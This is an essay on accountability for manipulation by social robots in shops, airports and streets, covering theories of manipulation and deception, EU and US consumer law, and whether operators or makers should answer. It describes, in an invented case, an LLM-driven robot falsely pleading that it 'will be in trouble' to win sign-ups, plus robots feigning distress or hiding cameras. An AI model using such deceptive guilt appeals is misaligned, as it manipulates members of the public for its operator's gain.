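# Accountability for manipulation by social robots in public places

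## Social robots in public places, manipulation and accountability

A social robot is a physical robot built to interact with people through speech, gaze, gesture or displayed emotion. Nyholm et al. (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, give the usual, broader definition of a robot as an embodied machine with sensors that take in its surroundings and actuators (motors and other moving parts) that respond to them, in order to perform a task. A robot vacuum cleaner fits that definition but is not social. Social robots do not have to look human. Paro, for example, looks like a baby seal and soothes some of the people who handle it, while humanoid robots such as Pepper and NAO have stylised human bodies. Social robots of every shape rely on anthropomorphism, people's tendency to attribute human qualities to things, and their designers encourage it with facial expressions, personalities and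 even genders.

Social robots work in shopping malls, airports, hospitals and universities, according to *From Framework to Reliable Practice* (Oruma, Colomo-Palacios and Gkioulos, 2025). In early October 2026, a Chinese company was placing 100 humanoids in 100 cookware stores, where they greet shoppers and recommend pots and pans (Xinhua, *Humanoid robots as your new cookware shopping buddy*, 2026). During the national holiday that same week, robots at a theme park in South China answered children's questions about marine animals (China Daily, *Robots wow travelers over weeklong holiday*, 2026). In Japan, All Nippon Airways and the company avatarin are extending a service that helps passengers at regional airports through robots that people operate from Kansai International Airport (Falconer, *ANA and avatarin roll out remote passenger support using 'newme' robots*, August 2026).

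Humanoid robots are still few compared with the roughly 5 million industrial robots in use, but shipments are rising fast. Manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024, and *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. That projection counts humanoids bound for factories and laboratories together with those that meet the public, and it leaves out social robots without a human shape, so it is at best a rough guide to how often people will encounter social robots.

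Most of these robots work in public settings, meaning places that people enter without having chosen to use the robot, such as a shop, station, museum, hospital lobby or street. A robot there can give directions, but it can also sell things, collect personal details or ask for favours, and its owner may gain when people agree.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

A robot that gets someone to buy a pan has influenced them, just as a good shop assistant would. Whether the influence is wrong depends on the methods used.

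Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, give the best-known account of how persuasion, coercion and manipulation differ. Persuasion openly gives a person reasons to evaluate, and coercion openly narrows the options until only one rational choice is left. Manipulation, on their account, is intentional and covert influence on someone's decision that targets and exploits weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision.

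They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, in which the manipulator plants a false belief. Their example is someone who wants a partner to clean the house and invents a visit from the partner's mother. But a manipulator can also work on guilt, temptation or a mental shortcut such as the habit of following the crowd, and none of these requires a lie. A robot in a cookware shop that compares two pans by weight and price is using persuasion. If it announces that only one pan is left while the storeroom is full, it is deceiving the shopper. If it waits until the shopper hesitates and then truthfully mentions that most customers take the more expensive pan, it comes close to manipulation.

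Nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, may or may not be manipulative. Susser and colleagues do not consider nutrition labels manipulative, but they find it plausible that putting healthy food at eye level is manipulative, though perhaps justified. A dark pattern is a design feature that pushes people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a large green "yes" on a robot's screen above a tiny grey "no".

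The hidden-influence account has well-known problems with borderline cases. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that it covers too much, because many hidden influences are harmless, and too little, because some manipulation is done openly. The account also has the odd implication that a sufficiently frank notice on a robot would stop its influence from counting as manipulation, since manipulation would be hidden by definition.

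Robots' appeals to guilt are hard to classify as manipulation because they can be made openly. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a cleaning robot asked people to step aside with the words "I'm just a poor cleaner who has to do its job." The person hears the appeal and knows what it is for. Susser and colleagues argue that someone who openly guilts another person has usually tried to conceal the strategy and failed, and that the attempt at concealment makes it manipulation. That argument works less well for a robot whose designers didn't try to conceal anything. A broader definition suits robots better, in which manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement, often without their noticing. Concealment is then common but not essential, so the cleaning robot's appeal still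 counts as manipulation.

The drawback of the broader definition is that it gives an observer less to look for. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which deals with robots that adapt to individual users, concludes that detecting influence is not enough to identify manipulation. An evaluator also has to compare the influence with the user's goals and the designer's objectives.

Deception by robots has a literature of its own, and much of it uses a scheme from John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal* (2020). On Danaher's definition a robot deceives when it uses a signal (a statement, a gesture, a facial expression) in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to such a signal, and when this serves some ulterior end belonging to the robot or to a third party. Danaher distinguishes three kinds by what the signal is about:

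- External state deception concerns the world outside the robot. A diagnostic robot gives a patient a false picture of their health to tempt them into treatment they do not need.
- Superficial state deception suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks. Critics who worry about this have in mind robots that cry, laugh or express concern.
- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or inner state that the robot has. A robot turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera goes on recording them.

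Researchers have also used the scheme outside philosophy. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024) describes a study, led by Andres Rosero of George Mason University, that set scenarios for the three kinds of deception in medical, cleaning and retail work.

Of the three kinds of deception, Danaher considers concealed capacities the gravest, a form of betrayal. He thinks a robot's lies about the outside world should be judged by the same standards as human lies. Displays of feeling, he argues, are in most cases not deception, because outward behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of the inner states of a person or a robot. A show of affection misleads only when it is inconsistent with the rest of what the robot does. This last argument seems weaker in a shopping centre than in a home, because checking for consistency requires seeing a lot of the robot's behaviour, and a shopper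 who meets it for one minute sees almost none.

Danaher also asks whose motives the robot's signals really serve, a question that leads from deception to accountability. He names it after Cyrano de Bergerac, who wrote another man's love letters.

### Accountability, blame and liability

People often use "accountability" as praise, to mean roughly good conduct. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which one party can hold another to account. Accountability as a mechanism is the sense that matters when a robot has misled someone.

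Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a regulator, an auditor, a parliament, a professional body or a journalist. Consequences need not be fines. Ombudsmen in many countries, for example, obtain redress even though they cannot punish anyone. But some consequence must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only providing information.

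Transparency and control resemble accountability but fail this test. A company that publishes its robot's instructions is transparent, which may help a forum, but no forum has questioned the company yet. A city that bans robots from a station controls conduct in advance, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct. Bovens wrote about European public institutions, which must formally account to many forums at once. A firm with a robot in a shop may have to account to hardly anyone, so the first question in the private case is whether a forum exists.

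Moral responsibility, unlike accountability, concerns whether someone deserves blame, which depends on what they knew, what they intended and what they could have prevented. Legal liability concerns whether the law makes someone pay compensation or suffer a penalty, which it sometimes does without any fault. Accountability, moral responsibility and legal liability don't always occur together. For example, an operator might have to explain an incident to a regulator even though nobody deserves blame and no court would award damages, while a designer who deserves a good deal of blame might never have to explain what they did.

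A robot cannot itself be held legally accountable for manipulation because, as Barfield, Weng and Pagallo note in *Introduction to the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction*, robots are not legal persons under current law. They also find that existing and proposed rules pay little attention to robots' ability to express emotion and to read it in people, though scholars have long discussed liability for the damage robots cause. Manipulation tends to be neglected because a person whom a robot has talked into something usually has no injury to show.

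### The parties behind a robot

Bovens describes the problem of many hands, which forums face in any large organisation. So many people contribute to a decision that outsiders can hardly tell who did what. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, its head, any member for the conduct of all, or each individual in proportion to their own part. All four approaches assume a single organisation, but a robot in a public place usually has several behind it, tied together by contracts that the public never sees.

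| Party | Role | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Designs the robot and places it on the market | Face, voice, gestures, sensors, what the machine can record |
| Model supplier | Provides the language model or other AI model that produces the robot's speech or decisions | How the model follows instructions and what it refuses |
| Integrator | Joins robot, model and customer data into a working installation | The model's standing instructions and any filters on its output |
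| Operator | Puts the robot to work, as a business or public body | The task, the targets, the hours |
| Remote human controller | Steers the robot or speaks through it from elsewhere | Particular words and movements |
| Venue owner | Controls the place, as landlord, transport body or city | Whether the robot may be there, and on what terms |

One company may fill several of these roles, and some robots have no integrator or no remote controller. The operator corresponds roughly to the "deployer" in the EU's AI Act and, when it sells to consumers, to the "trader" in consumer law.

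The remote controller is easy to forget because the public may not know that one exists. People operate the Japanese airport robots remotely. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* discusses a study in which a Pepper robot welcomed participants to "my study" while a human operated it out of view. Such a robot can be hard to tell from one that runs on a language model. The difference matters greatly for accountability, because a person who chose the robot's words can explain why, and that person's employer can ask them to.

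Confusion over roles already appears in less commercial settings. HRI Value Compass' *Equity*, part of an online guide to values in human-robot interaction, summarises research in schools on robots that give pupils wrong information because of faulty input. Depending on the context, part of the responsibility falls on the teacher, the IT staff or the supplier.

### Bystanders

Most discussion of robots assumes a user who has bought the machine or at least decided to try it. In public places, many of the people a robot affects are bystanders, people nearby who did not choose to use it. The robot may still address, sense or influence them.

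In *Inconsequential Encounters*, Dobrosovestnova (2025) studied this with Starship delivery robots, small vehicles that carry orders along the pavements of Tallinn. People in the area came to see them as quasi-social, though they are not social robots in the strict sense. Dobrosovestnova combined street observation, interviews, online material and surveys, and found that responses ranged from briefly changing step to stopping to help the robot. Passers-by who helped had received no service from it, and their help could be seen as care, as unpaid work for a company, or as a dependency the company should have designed out. With Franziska Babel and Hannah Pelikan, Dobrosovestnova also mapped the positions other than user that people can occupy around such robots. The thesis places these relationships in three spheres (the service itself, the life of the street and public debate) and describes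 people other than the main users as "forgotten" participants in human-robot interaction research.

Oruma and colleagues tested a receptionist robot with 35 students and staff at a Norwegian university college. Even among these participants, 62.9% had never interacted with a social robot before. Each first received an information sheet and gave consent through an online form, and the researchers covered the robot's cameras to prevent accidental recording. A shopper who meets a robot gets none of that preparation. She has signed no contract and accepted no terms, she probably does not know the operator's name, and she is gone a minute later. Anyone who wanted to treat her as the complaining party would first need to identify and locate her.

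### An invented example: the loyalty scheme

In an invented case, a retailer leases a humanoid robot and stations it in the walkway of a shopping centre, where it greets visitors and invites them to join the retailer's loyalty scheme. One afternoon it begins telling people that it "will be in trouble" unless they sign up. Some laugh and walk on, but others type in their names and email addresses. The retailer had asked for more sign-ups, and the integrator had put that aim into the language model's instructions, but the model produced the line without anyone having written it.

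The elements of this case are ordinary. A store that opened in Qingdao in August leases robots as well as selling and repairing them, according to People's Daily Online's *First robot 6S experience store in east China's Qingdao opens* (2026), and the plea differs little from the cleaning robot's. Each visitor loses little, perhaps a few minutes and an email address, which is one reason such a case could go on for months without a complaint.

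The sentence also fits more than one of Danaher's categories. It is false about the outside world, since no manager will punish the machine. It suggests an inner state, something like fear of punishment, that visitors have no other reason to believe in. And the robot gives no sign that its instructions contain a sign-up target.

It is less clear whether this counts as manipulation on Susser and colleagues' account, because they require intention and nobody at any of the companies intended to make visitors feel guilty. One response is to focus on the person deceived, as Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) do in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, where they hold that deception can occur without any intention to deceive. Another is to look at the design phase, as *Responsible Personalisation* does, where goals such as maximising engagement or compliance already put influence ahead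 of the user's reflection. The second approach fits the loyalty scheme well, because people chose the aim of more sign-ups and set no limit on how the model could pursue it. It remains open which of them should have set that limit.

There are four competing views on accountability for manipulation by social robots. The first is that the operator is accountable, because it chose the robot's task and gains from the result. The second is that the maker and software suppliers are accountable, because they shaped what the robot can do and say before it was deployed. The third is that no single party can be blamed, because none had both the knowledge and the control that blame requires. The fourth focuses on evidence and calls for every robot to have a visible identifier and an ethical black box, and for someone to investigate incidents. The black box would record inputs, internal decisions and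 actions so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

Choosing between them depends partly on four disputed points. It is unclear how strongly robots sway people in public, and so how much is at stake. Experts disagree about whether an audit, a systematic check of the robot's behaviour against a stated standard by someone other than its builders, could detect manipulation. It is also unclear whether disclosure would protect the visitor in the walkway or whether she would read the notice and sign up anyway, and whether she could obtain a remedy if she later regretted signing up.

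## The case for holding the operator answerable

The case for holding operators answerable starts from their control over the robot and what they gain from it. In the loyalty scheme case, the retailer put the robot in the walkway, asked for more sign-ups and received the email addresses. An operator decides where the robot works, whom it approaches and what it tries to get from them. The operator also keeps the extra sales, and can switch the robot off the same afternoon if something goes wrong. Operators are usually the easiest party for the public to find too, because shops display their names, while most shoppers don't know which company's language model the robot uses.

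When a human seller manipulates customers, the employer is clearly answerable. If a sales assistant told shoppers that she would be in trouble unless they signed up, they would complain to her employer, who could not escape responsibility by blaming the agency that trained her. A retailer that replaces her with a robot has no obvious claim to better treatment. A tribunal in British Columbia took this view in 2024, after Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that the airline would accept a claim for its bereavement discount after the flight. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay compensation.

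Holding the operator answerable does not have to free the other companies from responsibility. If the operator is a retailer, it can use its contract with the firm that leased or installed the robot to demand repairs, records and a contribution to any fine. Visitors have no contract with any of these companies, so they would deal only with the operator, and the companies would settle the rest among themselves. This is a practical answer to the problem of many hands, but it assumes the operator has enough bargaining power to get those contract terms.

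### The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

EU consumer law already works much as supporters of this view would want. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers misleading and aggressive practices before, during and after a transaction, whether the trader uses a leaflet, a salesman or a robot. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal to replace the directive, points out that the directive also binds any trader who targets consumers in the EU, including traders established elsewhere.

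A trader is anyone acting for purposes related to their business, or anyone acting in a trader's name or on its behalf. The retailer clearly qualifies. The second part of the definition might also cover an integrator, or a company whose staff speak through the robot remotely, so the operator is answerable but may not be the only one.

The trader's conduct must be directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. Unless it is on the blacklist described below, it must also be likely to make consumers take a "transactional decision" that they would not otherwise have taken. This decision need not be a purchase. The EU Court of Justice held in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) that deciding to enter a shop can be enough. Joining a loyalty scheme probably counts too, since its purpose is to sell the retailer's goods, but a retailer could dispute this where membership is free and does not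 oblige members to buy anything.

An authority can then find the practice unfair in several ways. The most direct is to use the blacklist, an annex of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so nobody has to prove their effect. One entry, which is close to the loyalty scheme, covers explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they do not buy. The drafters evidently had a human seller in mind. A robot has no livelihood and the visitors were not buying anything, so a court that read the entry literally would not apply it to the robot's plea.

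The next route is to show that the practice is misleading. A practice misleads if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive, on matters such as price, availability, the trader's motives or the nature of the sales process. A robot that says only one pan is left when the storeroom is full clearly misleads. The claim that the robot "will be in trouble" gives a false reason for its request, which arguably concerns the motives for the practice. Omissions also count, including failing to make commercial intent clear when the context does not. This could cover a robot that looks like a public information point but steers people towards one retailer.

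Aggressive practices are those that significantly impair freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. The authority looks at timing, place and persistence, so a robot that follows a shopper down the aisle after a refusal could well qualify. Undue influence, however, requires the trader to exploit a position of power to apply pressure, and a small robot that pleads with people seems to have little power over them when they are free to walk away. Yet a robot with a face can play on people's sympathy in a way that a poster cannot.

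If none of these routes works, a general clause still prohibits practices that fall short of professional diligence, roughly the skill and care expected of an honest trader, and that materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. Leaving a sales robot unsupervised for months might well be a breach. The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform law, proposes stating explicitly that exploiting "digital asymmetry" breaches professional diligence. It also proposes extending the definition of commercial practices to what people encounter online, which shows how little attention shops and stations have received in the reform debate.

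All these tests except the blacklist depend on what kind of consumer is assumed. The usual standard is the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The retailer's best defence is probably that such a person knows a machine cannot get into trouble. But in *Compass Banca* (2024) the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even the average consumer's decisions, and *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), by the consumer federation BEUC, calls for a new definition of the term. An authority with experimental evidence that ordinary adults give in to a robot's pleas would have a much stronger case than one relying on intuition.

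The authority instead considers the average member of a clearly identifiable group if the practice is likely to affect only that group, its members are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. An operator whose robot attracts children would struggle to argue that their interest was unforeseeable.

Intention matters much less under the Directive than in philosophical accounts of manipulation. Courts and authorities can prohibit an unfair practice without proof of actual loss, intention or negligence. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015) the Court of Justice found that a cable company had misled a customer by giving a single wrong date, even though nobody had meant to. So the fact that no employee wrote or approved the robot's line would not help the retailer. This seems to be the strongest point in favour of the operator view,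 because a language model can produce a manipulative sentence that no human chose.

### Section 5 of the FTC Act

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive trade practices. In *Unfair and Deceptive Robots*, Hartzog (2015) argued that the FTC should take the lead on consumer robots. The prohibition applies to robot designers, to merchants and to organisations that use robots as part of a service, so it covers operators directly. Hartzog wrote before robots ran on language models, but the legal tests were already decades old.

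Deception means a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, to that consumer's detriment. The robot's claim to be in trouble is a representation, and it is material if it persuades people to hand over their details. The parties would dispute whether a reasonable consumer believes it. As Hartzog notes, the law allows some inaccuracy in selling, such as puffery, and many robots that mislead people may be doing no more than a salesperson who adapts to each customer.

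An operator may also deceive by omission if it doesn't disclose that a person is controlling the robot. Hartzog asks whether using a hidden controller to obtain information resembles "pretexting", the practice of getting personal information under a false identity, which the FTC treats as deceptive. People may tell a machine things they would keep from a stranger. The comparison seems fair if an operator lets them think they are talking to a machine while an employee listens, at least where the operator wants the information for itself.

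Unfairness is a separate test. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC has used its unfairness power against high-pressure selling. Its policy statement gives the example of sellers who take a home appliance apart for "inspection" and refuse to put it back together until the owner signs a service contract.

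Robots can apply pressure in less visible ways, such as by exploiting people's emotional attachment to them. Hartzog imagines a vacuum cleaner that has told a family jokes for years and one day coughs, looks up and says it will die unless they buy a software upgrade. He calls robots that nudge people the "murkiest" area for the FTC, because exploiting an attachment can be harder to spot than a lie and even harder to regulate consistently.

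Deception is a better basis than unfairness for a case against the loyalty scheme, because each visitor lost little and could have walked past. The FTC has not ordinarily treated emotional impact as the kind of injury that makes a practice unfair, although Hartzog thinks this has been changing and cites a federal judge who was open to recognising non-monetary harm. The FTC does accept that a small harm to many people can be substantial, and a chain with a hundred robots could repeat the same plea many thousands of times. Unfairness would be needed against a robot that never said anything false, and the outcome there is much less certain.

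### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Directive with a regulation that keeps its substance, applies directly in every member state and adds a chapter on digital practices. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the Act entered into force, so the Directive still governs robots in EU shops. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the more important reason for switching to a regulation is enforcement, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly.

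Article 10 would bar traders from building or running online interfaces in ways "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to distort their economic behaviour in other ways. The wording follows the Digital Services Act, but that rule applies only to online platforms, while Article 10 would bind every trader with an online interface. A breach would count as unfair in itself, without any inquiry into diligence or the average consumer.

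Whether Article 10 would cover a robot in a shop depends on the meaning of "online interface". The Digital Services Act defines the term as any software, including websites and applications. The EU's current regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities defines it more narrowly, as software, run by or for a trader, that gives consumers access to the trader's goods or services. If the new Act adopts either definition, it would very probably cover the sign-up form on a robot's touch screen. It would arguably cover the robot's speech, since software produces it, often over an internet connection, but lawmakers' examples are websites and apps. A drooping head, a hurt expression or a body that blocks the aisle seems least likely to fit the definition, even though software controls the motors.

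The Act would also cover a robot that falls outside Article 10. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) stress that the Act would govern commercial practices both online and offline, so they consider its title a misnomer. The old rules on misleading and aggressive practices would still apply to the robot's voice and gestures. But the same appeal to guilt could then break a specific prohibition if shown on the robot's screen and require a full case-by-case assessment if spoken aloud.

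Experience suggests that this difference would matter. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues that dark patterns spread even though existing law often prohibited them, because regulators had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments. The EU proposal therefore blacklists ten digital practices outright, including fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A robot that asks again each time a shopper says no is doing the last of these aloud.

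The Commission could add to this digital part of the blacklist by delegated act, without a new law from Parliament and Council. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power but object that it leaves out offline practices, and they would extend it to the whole blacklist. The objection is strong for robots. Suppose shops across Europe began using robots that feign distress when customers refuse. If such behaviour counted as offline, the Commission could not blacklist it by this route, however clear the evidence of harm. A constitutional argument against extending the power is that a delegated act may not change the essential elements of a law, and disputes over whether new outright bans do so are likely, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. But that difficulty already exists for the digital list, so it gives no particular reason to treat a robot's voice differently from its screen.

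The proposal would also change the vulnerability test. It would replace infirmity with disability, and add to age and credulity any misfortune or other circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues see this as useful recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, considers vulnerability to commercial pressure situational and says it can come from exhaustion, loneliness or money worries. The new test would probably cover a bereaved person in a hospital lobby, but might not cover a tired parent in a shopping centre, because tiredness may not be grave enough. Yet a robot that reads faces could be well placed to pick out tired people.

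The Commission could fine an operator up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but only in cases that it took on itself, for widespread infringements with a Union dimension. Under the current cooperation rules, that means likely harm in at least two-thirds of member states, together representing at least two-thirds of the EU's population. A large retail chain could meet that threshold, but the operator of a robot in one shopping centre could not. In cross-border cases handled by national authorities, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. Purely local cases would depend on national penalties.

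Article 11 would require companies that hire influencers to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that the influencers comply with the rules. The company that commissions the persuasion would thus have to supervise whoever carries it out, which fits the operator view. A modest addition to the text could impose the same duty on a retailer that hires a robot and its software.

### Charities, campaigns and public bodies

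Consumer law applies only when a robot is used in connection with trade. If the robot in the walkway used the same plea to collect donations for a hospital or win votes for a candidate, the Directive would probably not apply, because neither the donor nor the voter is being offered a product. In the United States, the FTC has no authority over non-profit organisations or common carriers, as Hartzog notes, so it cannot regulate a charity's robot and may not be able to regulate a railway company's.

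An organisation's legal status matters less in the EU. In *BKK Mobil Oil* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a public health insurance fund counted as a trader under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive when it gave its members misleading information about leaving. The Directive could therefore cover a public museum's robot when it sells tickets but not when it asks for a donation.

The reasons for holding operators answerable apply equally to a charity or a political party, which also chooses the robot's aim, gains from the result and can switch the robot off. Some forums for complaints exist, though they may lack the right rules. In the United Kingdom, the Fundraising Regulator's code forbids undue pressure on potential donors, and the regulator can investigate complaints but cannot fine anyone. Since October 2025, EU rules have required political advertisements to identify their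 sponsor, which helps the public find the operator but does not limit appeals to guilt. Data protection law covers charities and public bodies as well as businesses, and it places the main duties on whoever decides why and how to use personal data. The visitor who typed in her email address would therefore have someone to complain to, but the law offers little to a person who only put a coin in a box.

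Manipulation is harder to judge when a robot is giving public information. A health authority's robot that frightens people into a vaccination may be serving their interests, and no sale takes place. The authority also answers to more forums than a shop does, including its parent ministry, elected representatives and perhaps an ombudsman. These forums are unlikely to apply tests as specific as the Directive's, so they might judge the same conduct differently.

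### Operators who cannot see inside the robot

The most serious objection to holding the operator answerable is that the operator may not know what its robot will say. A retailer that leases a humanoid cannot inspect the language model, and the supplier may change the model without notice. Hartzog asks how culpable people are for operating robots whose algorithms they do not understand, and leaves the question open. Fining a party that cannot fix the fault may be both unfair and useless.

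The FTC has dealt with a simpler version of the problem. DesignerWare created and licensed software that displayed fake registration pages on people's computers to collect their personal information. The FTC charged DesignerWare with providing the "means and instrumentalities" for unfair practices, and it also charged at least six businesses that had used the software. Buying a deceptive tool from someone else did not protect them. Those businesses, however, used a feature built to gather information, while the retailer with the robot asked for more sign-ups and had never seen the sentence the robot produced.

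Still, an operator can learn a good deal about what its robot does without understanding the model. It can send an employee to stand in the walkway for an hour, read a sample of transcripts, and watch for a sudden doubling in sign-ups. It can also use the lease to require advance notice of updates. In the loyalty scheme case, anyone who listened for an afternoon would have heard the plea. Listening would not work for a robot that adapted its approach to each visitor, because every conversation might look harmless on its own and the pattern would show up only in data held by the supplier. A small shop on standard leasing terms might not get that data even if it asked.

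These limits affect what the operator should have to answer for. The operator can always stop the robot, explain what aim it set and show what checks it made, and it seems reasonable to require this whether or not it was at fault. Heavy penalties are harder to justify if the operator checked the robot with ordinary care and the supplier changed it afterwards than if the operator never listened to what the robot said. The Directive allows for this distinction between duties and penalties, since an authority can prohibit a practice without proving negligence and still take the trader's conduct into account when it sets a fine.

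Pressure on operators may also improve robots indirectly, if shops refuse to lease machines that come without usable records. This depends on whether shops have a choice of suppliers. Where a few firms supply most robots or models, holding only operators answerable would exempt the people best able to correct the robots' behaviour, which is why the EU AI Act also places duties on suppliers.

### Landlords, transport bodies and cities

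The claim that the public can find the operator is strongest inside the operator's own shop. In a shared walkway, a visitor may reasonably assume the shopping centre runs the robot. At an airport, she might see an airline's logo on a robot that a robotics firm supplied and a person in another city is controlling. In either place, she can find the venue owner, which usually knows who the operator is because it let the robot in.

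A landlord can use the lease to require the operator's name and a complaints number on the robot, forbid approaches to unaccompanied children, reserve a right to see transcripts, and order the robot out the same day. A consumer authority would struggle to do these things quickly. With these powers, the landlord can serve as a forum in Bovens's sense. But some retail rents depend on the tenant's turnover, so the landlord may profit from the manipulation it is supposed to police. The lease is also private, and visitors cannot read or enforce it.

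Current consumer law gives authorities little power over a landlord that only rents out the space. A landlord that ran the robot, or used it to promote the centre, would itself be a trader. The American theory of means and instrumentalities covers companies that help others deceive, but Hartzog reports that the FTC has used it only occasionally, and he expects the agency to use it against robotics companies only in extreme cases. Renting out floor space helps less directly than supplying software. A better rule might require venue owners to keep a register of the robots they admit and to pass complaints on, and make them liable for manipulation only if they ignored a known problem or took a share of the proceeds.

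Public venue owners can restrict solicitation, within limits. In *International Society for Krishna Consciousness v. Lee* (1992), the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on soliciting money inside the terminals of New York's main airports. The Court reasoned that a skilled and unprincipled solicitor can target people who cannot easily get away, and that travellers in a hurry are unlikely to stop and complain. Both points apply to a robot at least as well as to a person. But in a companion decision, the Court struck down the same airports' ban on distributing literature, so a US transport body cannot simply exclude every robot whose message it dislikes.

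Cities can use permits to regulate robots on streets. San Francisco decided in 2017 to require permits for delivery robots and cap their number on its pavements, mainly out of concern for pedestrians' safety and space. A city could add conditions about identification, following people and repeated requests without judging what a robot may say. Conditions on what robots say would be easier to challenge, above all for political and charitable robots, which consumer law does not cover. A city that puts its own information robot in its own station is both operator and venue owner, so it should not be the only body that hears complaints about the robot.

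## The case for holding makers and software suppliers answerable

A retailer can switch off the robot in its walkway, and a city can order one off the street, but only the companies that build the robot and its software can change how other units behave. If the humanoids in a hundred cookware stores began pleading with customers, each store's manager would have to notice the problem, whereas the supplier could correct it everywhere with one update.

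Much of a robot's power to influence people is also built in before an operator switches it on. The maker chooses the large eyes, the childlike voice and the way the head droops after a refusal. The model supplier trains the language model, which shapes any tendency it has to flatter, plead or persist after someone says no. The operator may see only a short menu of settings, so it seems a bit unfair to blame a shop for a feature like the drooping head, which it did not design.

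Makers and model suppliers can also learn more about a robot than any shop can. They can test it on hundreds of people before selling it, and if they collect data from working units, they can compare thousands of encounters. Accident law often places responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, which is rarely the shop when every unit has the same fault.

### Harm that nobody intended

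Sharkey and Sharkey reject the companies' obvious defence that they meant no harm, arguing that whether someone has been deceived depends on what that person comes to believe. Paro's manufacturer could offer this defence, since it wanted to comfort people and never set out to convince anyone that the seal was alive. They note that the viceroy butterfly deceives birds without intending to, because its markings resemble those of the monarch, which birds recognise as inedible. They also mention people with dementia who take an ordinary baby doll for a real child and give up their own bed for it, though its manufacturer was only making a toy.

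Sharkey and Sharkey judge a deception by its likely effects on individuals and society, whatever the motives behind it, so they don't think every such illusion is wrong. A robot can harmlessly entertain an audience that knows about the illusion, but it does harm if it leads a lonely person to neglect friends.

Sharkey and Sharkey do not hold the robot responsible, because people write its program or set up the conditions in which it learns. Even when robots in one experiment evolved the ability to send each other misleading signals, humans had designed the process and chosen its goal. Users contribute to the illusion, but Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that people have much choice about responding to a machine that seems needy. They therefore assign part of the responsibility to developers, programmers and sellers who should have foreseen a harmful deception, and criticise marketing that credited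 the toy robot Cozmo with "real emotions". In the loyalty scheme case, nobody foresaw the exact sentence the robot produced, but a company that trains a model on human conversation and sells it for use in shops could well foresee appeals to pity, since human sellers make them too.

Many people help to build a robot, so Sharkey and Sharkey expect disputes about responsibility and would put the burden of proof on manufacturers and sellers. As with medicines, a company would have to show that an application causes no psychological harm and infringes no human rights. Sensitive applications, such as those involving young children or vulnerable older people, could be illegal until someone produced convincing evidence of benefit.

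The comparison with medicines suits robots in care homes better than robots in shopping centres. Researchers can follow care home residents for months, but a shop robot's effect on a passer-by may last a minute, and no trial would find psychological harm from a wasted minute. A theory that judges deception by its harm is therefore little help in judging manipulation that barely harms each person.

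### Dishonest anthropomorphism

A more specific argument concerns the body the maker gives the robot. People read faces and gestures automatically, and a designer can use that habit to mislead them. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski and three roboticists proposed a principle of "honest anthropomorphism" in *Averting Robot Eyes*. *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019), by Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger, sets out the basic types of dishonest anthropomorphism and the harms they can cause. Eyes are the simplest example. Two eyes on the front of a head suggest that a robot sees only what is in front of it, so a person behind it feels unobserved, even if its cameras cover the whole room.

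*Block that metaphor* (2018), a column about an early draft by Leong and Selinger, says they wanted engineers to use their taxonomy in "privacy by design", which means building privacy protection into a product from the start. The column contrasts their approach with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which treat the robot as an independent agent and so distract from the manufacturer that has entered people's personal space through the robot.

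One advantage of the concept is that outsiders can often apply it without knowing what anyone intended, by comparing what a feature suggests with what the machine does. This works best for sensors and less well for emotions, because people disagree about whether a show of disappointment misleads anyone who knows that robots have no feelings. But if the maker added the drooping head because tests showed that it raised sign-ups, the case for calling it dishonest is much stronger, and only the maker could have made that choice.

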